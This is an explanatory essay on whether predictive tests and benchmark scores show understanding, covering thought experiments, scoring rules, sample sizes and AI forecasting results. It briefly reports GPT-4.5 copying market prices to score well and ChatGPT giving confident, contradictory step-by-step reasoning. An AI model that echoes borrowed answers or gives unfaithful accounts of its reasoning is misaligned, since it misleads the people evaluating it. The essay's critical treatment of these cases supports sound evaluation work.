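# Predictive tests of understanding, and why benchmark success may not show it

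## What does it mean to understand a domain?

A predictive test gives a person or a machine some information about a domain and scores its answers about the rest of that domain, past, present or future. Many physics exams work this way. A student might be told how long a ball has been falling and asked how far it has dropped. Teachers have long taken good marks on such tests as a sign that a student understands the subject, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often take high scores on similar tests as a sign that a program does. Whether they are right depends partly on the test and partly on what "understanding" means, which people can disagree about even when they agree about every score.

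Philosophers often start from the loose, common-sense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, and that a person can do this more or less well. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, shows that accounts of understanding soon diverge beyond this starting point.

### Two programs and a falling object

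Their main example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measured distances and prints the one listed for that time. EQUATION calculates the distance instead, using d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds, that gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real object falls a little less far than EQUATION predicts, while LOOK-UP's measurements already include the effect of the air. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

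Suppose two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark thinks that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, because it scored higher. Dr Decode has looked at how the programs work and picks EQUATION, because its formula captures something about the process that produces the distances. Neither has a fact wrong, but they disagree about how performance relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks that giving correct answers at least partly *constitutes* understanding. Dr Decode thinks that it is only *evidence* of understanding, and that understanding itself is something else. Crossing the line first constitutes winning a race, so no further investigation could show that the winner came second. A fever, by contrast, is only evidence of an infection, and a doctor may find better evidence that there is none.

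AI researchers often leave it unclear which of the two they have in mind. They usually compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. One well-known kind of problem uses sentences such as "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and asks what was full. Replacing "full" with "empty" changes the right answer from the cup to the bottle. The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% of such questions right, hardly better than guessing. Five years later, large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict words) were scoring about 97% on one set, roughly as well as people, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). The magazine's columnist still doubted that the models understood the sentences, which would make no sense if the score constituted understanding. Similarly,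 Chen and colleagues notice that researchers rarely claim that a system understands the particular problems in a benchmark. Researchers claim instead that it can reason or that it understands language, and the score can only be evidence for claims that broad.

### What a system can do, or what it has inside

On an *ability-based* account, understanding a domain means being able to do certain things in it, such as make predictions, solve problems or recognise new instances. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and later philosophers concluded from this that someone understands the word "bottle" when they can use it properly in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, rests on a similar idea about intelligence.

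Anyone who holds this view, including Dr Benchmark, could still side with EQUATION, because an ability covers more than the questions on one test. For a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION prints 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has nothing to print because its table holds only whole seconds. Suppose LOOK-UP is right about every time in its table and wrong about all others. Then 83% of the test questions must have come from the table. On a test that took only half its questions from there, LOOK-UP would score 50%, well behind EQUATION if EQUATION's own score stayed near 76%.

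AI developers guard against pure memorising with held-out questions, which they draw from the same source as the training material but keep out of training. Good answers to these show that a system has learned more than a list, but they don't show how it will cope with a distribution shift, which is a difference between the kind of cases in its training or earlier tests and the kind it now meets. For EQUATION, a dropped feather would be such a shift, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which greatly affects how a feather falls. Image-recognition programs have mislabelled familiar objects photographed from unusual angles, and researchers often treat such failures as failures of understanding.

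The main difficulty for ability-based accounts is inferring what a system can do from what it has done. If EQUATION predicts well for objects falling in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests narrow down the answer, but any finite set of tests leaves some cases untested. Performance can also mislead. Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) point out in *Do Machines Understand?* that an agent can complete a task by following a list of instructions without understanding it, and can fail a task for reasons unrelated to understanding.

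On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what a system contains, such as its representations or algorithms. Researchers often look for a world model, which is an internal model of how a domain's states are structured and how they change. The system can use this model to make predictions. This kind of account directly explains Dr Decode's preference, because EQUATION contains an explicit statement of how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. The programs differ in this way even when they print identical answers.

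Specifying which inner properties count, and then finding them, is hard. With EQUATION one can read the formula. A large language model contains billions of unlabeled numbers, and the techniques for decoding them work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. Researchers therefore often infer the inner structure from the system's performance, which means relying again on the scores they wanted to look beyond. A system may also have the right inner structure without using it properly. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of us would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if brain scans showed the law encoded in their head but they regularly misapplied it. This seems right, and it suggests that an inner model counts toward understanding only if it guides what the system does, which makes a combination of the two accounts attractive.

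Some philosophers also require a certain causal history. On their view, a system understands strawberries only if it acquired its model or ability through some suitable connection with actual strawberries, even if only through texts by people who had seen them. Others also require experience, as a mother does when she tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is.

### Right answers from a rulebook and from a list

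Two thought experiments have done the most to persuade people that right answers need not show understanding. The better known is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People know that he didn't eat it, even though this isn't stated in the story, and the program could give that answer too. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

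Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand back in response to others, going only by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions, and after some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and so doesn't understand Chinese either.

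The most common response is the systems reply, according to which the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes critics who reply that the memorised program would amount to a second mind in the same head, so the English speaker's ignorance would not be evidence about what the other mind understood. This reply doesn't establish that there is a second mind, but it does show that the man's own report can't settle the question.

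Searle concluded from the Chinese Room that running a program, whether or not it is a look-up table, is never sufficient for understanding. If he is right, running EQUATION is no more sufficient than running LOOK-UP, and the argument counts against model-based accounts that require only the right program as much as against ability-based ones.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers, and the argument carries over fairly naturally to understanding. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the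 person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, prints the fourth, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He allowed that a machine which produced its replies differently, such as by learning and solving problems, might be intelligent.

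An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's look-up machine. Block himself roughly estimated that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine's list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair philosophical answer, but the size of the list matters a good deal to someone setting tests. A wide enough range of unforeseen questions rules out pure look-up, since no real machine could store all the answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller store of answers combined with some tricks, a possibility Block also raised. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic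 behaviour and not its inner processes. If that is correct, the example does not refute ability-based accounts.

### "What if things had been different?"

The philosopher James Woodward offers a more exact idea of what EQUATION has and LOOK-UP lacks. He starts from a problem with a theory Carl Hempel developed in the mid-twentieth century. For Hempel, we understand why something happened when we can deduce, from laws of nature and the circumstances, that it was to be expected. But we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Woodward's *Explanation* reviews this and other counterexamples.

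His own proposal, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), is that an explanation must answer a range of questions of the form "what if things had been different?" He illustrates it with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the field is

E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. From this one can read off that twice the charge would give twice the field, and that at twice the distance the field would be half as strong. The law behind the formula also yields the field for other shapes, such as a sphere. The derivation shows what makes no difference, too: the wire could be copper or iron.

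The imagined change must be what Woodward calls an intervention, which roughly means that it alters one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect whether a storm comes. So the barometer doesn't explain the storm, even though it helps predict it. Philosophers still dispute whether accurate prediction is ever enough for understanding.

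Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, applies the idea behind Woodward's theory of explanation to the person who understands. He suggests that to grasp how a system works is to be able to anticipate how a change in one part would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. Suppose a woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who hears about it from a reliable witness knows that the knock caused the spill, but might be unable to tell whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. In that case, they know the cause of the spill but don't yet understand why it happened.

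By this standard EQUATION does rather well. With g set to the Moon's value, about 1.6 m/s², it gives a fall of 3.2 metres in two seconds. The formula doesn't include the object's mass, so it also correctly implies that mass makes no difference when air resistance is negligible. LOOK-UP's table supports neither conclusion. But EQUATION has no term for air resistance, so it can't predict how a feather would fall through air.

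### Which system, and which target?

EQUATION, then, may understand free fall in a vacuum but not the fall of everyday objects through air. LOOK-UP might even count as understanding something, if the target is as narrow as how far these objects fell in these numbers of seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore want every claim to take the form "system S understands target T", and naming S and T is the first of the five steps they propose for judging such claims. "Language" is a poor choice of T, because it could mean word meanings, English syntax or several other things, and a system might do well on one and badly on another. The sense of "understand" may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language is probably a different sort of achievement from understanding a person.

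We also need to specify which system we are asking about. "Do large language models understand logic?" could refer to the whole class of models, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with a person who guides it through each problem. The same ambiguity exists for people, since a student who can't finish a proof in her head may manage it with pencil and paper. It can be hard to resolve for commercial AI products, because what looks like one model may pass different questions to different models, and an outside tester may be unable to find out which one produced a given answer.

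## How does a predictive test work, and how is it scored?

The test given to LOOK-UP and EQUATION was about as simple as a predictive test can be. Each question supplied one quantity and required one other, and each answer was marked right or wrong. Most domains have many more variables, and the test writer has to decide which to reveal, which to ask about, and how to mark an answer such as "probably". *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) sets out a general method for making the first two decisions.

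### What to reveal and what to ask

In their recipe, the given information is a list of facts, each giving a variable's value at a particular time. The query takes the same form, usually with something missing. If the value is missing, the question might be "how far will the ball have fallen after two seconds?" If the time is missing, it might be "when will the ball have fallen 20 metres?" If nothing is missing, it is a yes-or-no question. The system may offer several answers and give its confidence in each.

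The given facts must be connected to the query, or even a system that understood the domain perfectly could only guess. Bieger and Thórisson require a chain of causes and effects that runs at least partly through the domain under test. Someone who is told how long a ball has been falling and asked how loudly it will hit the floor needs to know about both falling and floors, so they might understand falling and still answer wrongly.

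The running example is a binary adder, a small electronic circuit that adds three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. It gives the total as two binary digits, Y for the twos and X for the ones. The circuit also contains delays, so a change in an input takes time to reach the outputs.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Y | X | Combinations of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 3 |
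| two | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most familiar kind of question goes from cause to effect. For example, if A and B are 1 and C is 0, the total is two, so Y will be 1 and X will be 0 once the delays have passed. A system that understands the circuit should get this right every time.

Questions can also run from effect to cause. Suppose a system is told that Y is 1 and X is 0, and must say what A was. Two of the three inputs must have been 1, but the system can't tell which two. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the best possible answer is that A was 1 with a probability of two-thirds. A test that required a definite answer would mark even a system with perfect understanding wrong a third of the time. Bieger and Thórisson therefore advise choosing facts that narrow the answer down to one value. For example, if Y and X are both 1, A must have been 1.

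A third possibility is to reveal one output and ask about the other. Neither output causes the other, but both depend on the inputs. If X is 0, the total was either zero, which can happen in one way, or two, which can happen in three. Y is therefore 1 with a probability of three-quarters. A system could work this out by reasoning back to the inputs and then forward to Y. It could also give the same answer without knowing that the circuit adds anything, if it had watched the outputs long enough to notice that Y is 1 in three-quarters of the cases where X is 0.

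A small change to the question distinguishes these two systems. Suppose the tester fixes C at 0 and tells both systems. X is now 0 only when A and B are equal, and they are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, so the right answer drops to one-half. The system that had only noticed the old proportion would still answer three-quarters. This is the kind of "what if things had been different?" question that Woodward thinks an explanation must answer.

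Bieger and Thórisson prefer a set of narrow questions to a single test that reveals all the inputs and asks for all the outputs of the whole circuit. The single test would still have to be repeated for many input values and times, and a wrong answer would show only that something was missing. The narrower questions together cover every variable, the relations among the parts, and the relations between the circuit and its surroundings, so the results form a sort of map of what the system understands. Even then, a failure can be hard to interpret, because the system may have an accurate model of the circuit but be bad at reasoning backwards, or have no way to give more than one answer.

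Prediction is one of their four kinds of test. The other three test whether a system can achieve goals, explain, and create or recreate the thing in question. In the goal test for the adder, everything starts at 0 and the system has to make X equal 1 before a deadline. It can see C but control only A and B, and one point inside the circuit must stay at 0. It has to plan backwards from X and allow for the delays. In an explanation test, the system might have to say why an AND gate has just switched on, given that the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one input was already on and the other has just come on, a good explanation is that the second came on. In a recreation test, the system might have to build an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

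Bieger and Thórisson call an evaluation that tests only prediction the "least-thorough" kind, and they think each further kind of test improves it. Their main reason is that a system can often predict from correlations alone, as with the barometer and the storm. They think a system without understanding might pass any one kind of test but is unlikely to pass all four. This is plausible, though they report no experiment to support it, and much depends on how hard the predictive questions are. For example, the question with C fixed at 0 asks only for a prediction, but the old correlation gives the wrong answer.

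### Marking a probability

When the best answer to a question is a probability, such as 75%, a tester needs a way to score it. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

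The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. It differs most from the Brier score over confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who had called the event impossible would score minus infinity.

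Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster's expected score is best when it reports what it believes. Suppose it believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. Its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Counting right and wrong answers has a similar defect, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer.

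Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and only the first two happen. The penalties are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.047. That average means little without a comparison. Since two of the three events happened, a natural baseline is to forecast 2/3 every time, which would score 0.222. The forecaster's *skill* is the share of the baseline penalty it avoided, 1 − 0.047/0.222, or 0.79. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because nobody knew beforehand that two-thirds of the events would happen. With only three questions, the result could also easily be luck.

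Forecasters also care about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen, about 20% of those it calls 20% likely happen, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest has a Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.25. So the Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

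A baseline is most clearly needed when the questions are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, points out that a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive. Some baselines are surprisingly hard to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Leading language models were consistently overconfident, and most did worse than they would have by always giving the rate at which such events happen as their probability.

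The baseline can also be another forecaster. The company Good Judgment sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 Senate races in the November US midterms with prices on the prediction market Polymarket, both from the day before the vote. The superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%.

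### How many questions are enough?

A system that answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly might still have a true error rate above zero. If it gets a fraction e of all such questions wrong, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for an error rate of 1%. The chance falls to 5% when e is about 0.0295, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n correct answers out of n is roughly 3/n.

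The calculation assumes that the tester drew the 100 questions independently and at random, and it applies only to further questions drawn in the same way. Even if LOOK-UP answered 100 questions about whole numbers of seconds correctly, the 3% bound would not apply to a question about 2.5 seconds.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, base their definition of understanding on this kind of sampling. They agree with Dr Benchmark that understanding a subject is simply answering questions about it well enough, and they see no use in looking inside the system for more. They start with a *scope*, which is a set of questions and how likely each is to come up. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1. A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0.

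The second condition catches occasional absurd answers that an average can hide. We accept that a good doctor doesn't know everything, but we would begin to doubt one who occasionally recommended amputation for a cold. "I don't know" is an allowed answer, and its score depends on the question. It might score 0 when the question is 1 + 1, but it is an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science.

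A large scope contains too many questions to ask them all, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate what a tester can conclude from a random sample. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. With 10,000 questions, this bound rises to 0.89. Ridiculous answers have to be so rare that testing for them takes a larger sample. One limit they consider is about 1 in 2,000, which would give a system a 95% chance of completing a 100-question test without a ridiculous answer. If a system gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions, the upper bound on its rate is still about 1 in 330, which is too high to meet this limit. Giving none in 10,000 is enough. Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculousness, which is longer than any exam a school could set. If people have to mark the answers at $10 each,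 testing a single AI model would cost $100,000, and the developer would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and the other half is literature, and the system describes the exact procedure it uses to multiply. The tester can check the procedure, give credit for the whole multiplication half, and ask all the remaining questions about literature. Each literature question is then worth about four questions from the original mixture for estimating the average grade, and about two for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers. Teachers do something similar when they ask students to show their working.

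This saving assumes that the system really used the procedure it described and that it would use it reliably every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state both assumptions openly, and their own example shows how badly the first can fail. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first, which these facts leave open. ChatGPT reasoned step by step that B did. When they asked if it was sure, it reasoned just as smoothly that C did. An explanation earns credit for other questions only if it is a definite procedure, such as code that the tester can run.

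Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of the time didn't understand any nontrivial domain, because the models gave ridiculous answers too often. Those models are now about three years old, and judging today's models would require new samples. The method also relies on a scope chosen in advance, and even LOOK-UP would pass if the scope were narrow enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham try to prevent this by saying that a useful scope should match a natural domain and include rephrased versions of its questions. They also note that question writers may leave out whatever seems too obvious to ask.

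Random sampling can also miss rare cases. Suppose an adder goes wrong only when all three inputs are 1, which happens once in 10,000 additions in normal use. A random test of 100 additions has about a 1% chance of including such a case, while a tester who checked every row of the table would find the fault at once. A careful tester would probably want both methods, because deliberate coverage is better at finding gaps and random sampling justifies a statement about the overall error rate.

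### Questions about the future

A language model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, in which case it doesn't have to work the answers out. Researchers call this contamination, and telling the model to ignore what it has seen doesn't seem to help. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2026 experiment in which models told to "forget" everything after a certain date still didn't behave like models that had never known it. Questions about the future avoid the problem because an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't be in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this as a reason for following ForecastBench, a continually updated benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

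ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. *Dataset questions* are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, and *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to figures in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 in 2024, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best language models scored about 0.122, even when they could see the crowd's forecasts on the market questions.

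By July 2026 that gap had more or less closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

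The superforecasters, however, had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

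It also raises a problem that matters more for understanding, because a system can score well on a market question by repeating the market's price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could see the market's forecasts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. This resembles Block's chess player relaying moves between two grandmasters. A sensible forecaster would use the price as evidence, but a forecast that only repeats it shows the traders' understanding rather than the system's.

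The natural remedy is to use the market price as the baseline. Dominus (2026) did this for the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, most of which were AI systems or variants of them. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten it. The two that came closest were Cassi's AI system and the median forecast of human superforecasters.

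The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions and the AI systems can't see the people's forecasts. To compare the two teams with the logarithmic score, Metaculus takes the probability that the AI team gave to each question's actual outcome, divides it by the probability that the human team gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems averaged −20 against ten professional forecasters, meaning they typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The AI average reached −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer season, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places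 on the combined leaderboard.

These impressive results have changed some minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. (De Neufville has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters.) It is less clear what understanding the systems have shown. The questions cover elections, share prices and sport, so a good average doesn't show understanding of any particular domain. And if a system can search the web freely, including for other people's forecasts, the tester isn't controlling the given information, which Bieger and Thórisson's recipe requires the tester to do.

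### Accurate predictions that are no use

People usually want forecasts to help them decide what to do, and similar forecasts can lead to very different decisions. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and place a virtual $100 bet on each. The models agreed on the likeliest result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Yet their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Luck may explain much of that spread, since a few surprising results can make a large difference over 104 bets.

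A prediction can also be accurate and useless. Suppose a robot checks once a second whether it is touching a wall. Over 1,000 seconds, it hits a wall ten times and stays against it for 20 seconds each time. A program that repeats the last reading is wrong only when contact begins or ends, so it makes 20 mistakes and is 98% accurate. A second program predicts every collision but also raises 30 false alarms, so it is 97% accurate. The first program scores higher, but the robot could never use it to avoid a wall, because it reports each collision only after it has happened.

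Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, make this point with a signal that switches on and off. One estimate rises shortly before the signal does, and another copies the signal's previous value. The copy has the lower total error even though it never anticipates anything. Kearney and colleagues admit the example is contrived. A perfect prediction would beat the copy, but the problem arises when a tester has to choose between two imperfect ones.

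They then ran an experiment in the video game Minecraft. A simulated agent moved around a walled pen and learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version could base its prediction on what the agent saw. The other received only a single constant input, so it could at best track whether the agent had just been touching a wall. Over 250,000 steps, the constant-input version accumulated less error on a standard measure of learning. That measure depends partly on how well a predictor does *given its inputs*, which favours a predictor with very little input, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this measure than against accuracy in general.

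The difference became obvious once other predictions depended on the first. The agent also learned to predict whether it would touch something if it turned left or right, using its own "touch" prediction as the target. When the tracking version supplied those targets, the agent kept predicting a wall on its left even as it turned away from it. The error scores for these later predictions differed only slightly between the two versions, and only a comparison with the actual layout of the pen showed how bad the predictions based on the tracking version were.

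Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at how the predictor learns as well as at its errors. Their algorithm gives each input a weight, which sets how much that input affects the prediction, and a step size, which sets how fast the weight changes. A useful input should end up with a large weight and a small step size, because the algorithm has learned that the input matters and has stopped revising its weight. Dividing the weight by the step size distinguished the tracking version from the one that could see, which comparing error scores had not done. They tried this in only one simple pen, and the method requires access to the system's weights and step sizes, which an outside tester often doesn't have.

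## Can past actions be read as records of predictions?

Kearney and colleagues could read their Minecraft agent's predictions directly from the program. Nobody can do that with a baby or a monkey, or give either one an exam, but both act, and an action with a purpose usually depends on some expectation. Someone who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning probably thinks it might rain. If observers could infer expectations from choices, any record of past behaviour would contain many predictions that nobody wrote down, and a tester could score them against what happened next.

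### Measuring belief by bets

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a method for inferring people's predictions from their actions. He started from the traditional approach of offering someone bets and finding the worst odds they will accept. If Anna will pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, she seems to give rain a 30% chance. Ramsey thought this was basically right but inexact, because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty.

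One of his examples involves no money at all. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Whether he bothers depends on how sure he is. Suppose that the wrong road would cost him L minutes, that his confidence in his own choice is p, and that asking would settle the matter. Not asking costs him (1 − p)L minutes on average, so the longest detour he should accept, c, is

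c = (1 − p)L, which gives p = 1 − c/L

If the wrong road would delay a traveler by an hour and he would go at most 15 minutes out of his way to ask for directions, he is 75% sure that his road is right.

This assumes that the traveller only wants to save time. Ramsey wanted to measure desires from choices too, so he began with an event the person doesn't care about, such as a coin toss. Suppose Anna prefers a concert ticket to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the ticket on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, however much she wants the ticket. The tester can now use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between that coin toss and a guaranteed cinema ticket, the cinema ticket's value to her is halfway between those of the concert ticket and the book. Once the tester knows how much she values different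 outcomes, the tester can infer from her choices about rain how likely she thinks rain is.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that consistent preferences should satisfy, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He proved that anyone who satisfies them all chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one scale of values, and picked the option with the highest average value. His approach also lets a tester compare beliefs without measuring desires first. If Anna would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if the buses strike, she thinks rain is more likely. This only works if she would want the prize equally in both cases, so the prize couldn't be an umbrella, which she would want more if it rained.

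### One umbrella, many explanations

Suppose that carrying an umbrella keeps a person dry but causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and that getting wet causes w units. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home causes pw units on average, while carrying it always causes 1. Carrying it therefore makes sense only when p is greater than 1/w.

One morning Anna is wearing a suit, so the harm of getting wet, w, is 5, and she takes the umbrella. She must think the chance of rain is above 0.20. On another morning, with the same sky and the same forecast, she is wearing old clothes, so w is 3, and she leaves the umbrella behind. She must think the chance is below 0.33. If her belief was the same both times, her choices show that it lies between 0.20 and 0.33, without anyone having to ask her for a number. A morning with w = 4 would narrow the range. If it rains on 60% of such mornings, her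 expectation was too low.

An observer usually sees the umbrella but not w, how much the person minds rain. Someone who thinks rain is 90% likely and barely minds it (w = 1.2) will carry an umbrella, and so will someone who thinks it 5% likely and dreads it (w = 25). Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may expect sunshine or may enjoy the rain. As Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, an observer can make sense of any behaviour by assuming strange enough beliefs and preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe the extreme case, where an agent's preferences may depend on the evidence in front of it. We can then always explain what the agent did by saying it preferred that response to that evidence, without its beliefs explaining any of it.

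Inferring a belief from an action requires knowing the person's goal. A chess player in a tournament is almost certainly trying to win, so if she gives up her queen, she probably expects to get something for it. It is harder to infer what a doctor believes when he orders a scan, because he might suspect a tumour or be worried about a lawsuit.

### Recovering a world model from choices

The ambiguity mostly goes away if the tester sets the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical proof on this idea. The proof concerns an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action given its situation and goal. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that some researchers already regard policies as implicitly containing a model of the world. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and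 inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues instead recover the world model from the policy and the goal.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here means an approximate list of these *transition probabilities*. The tester gives the agent goals made up of sub-goals in a set order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the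 proof uses only a small number of them.

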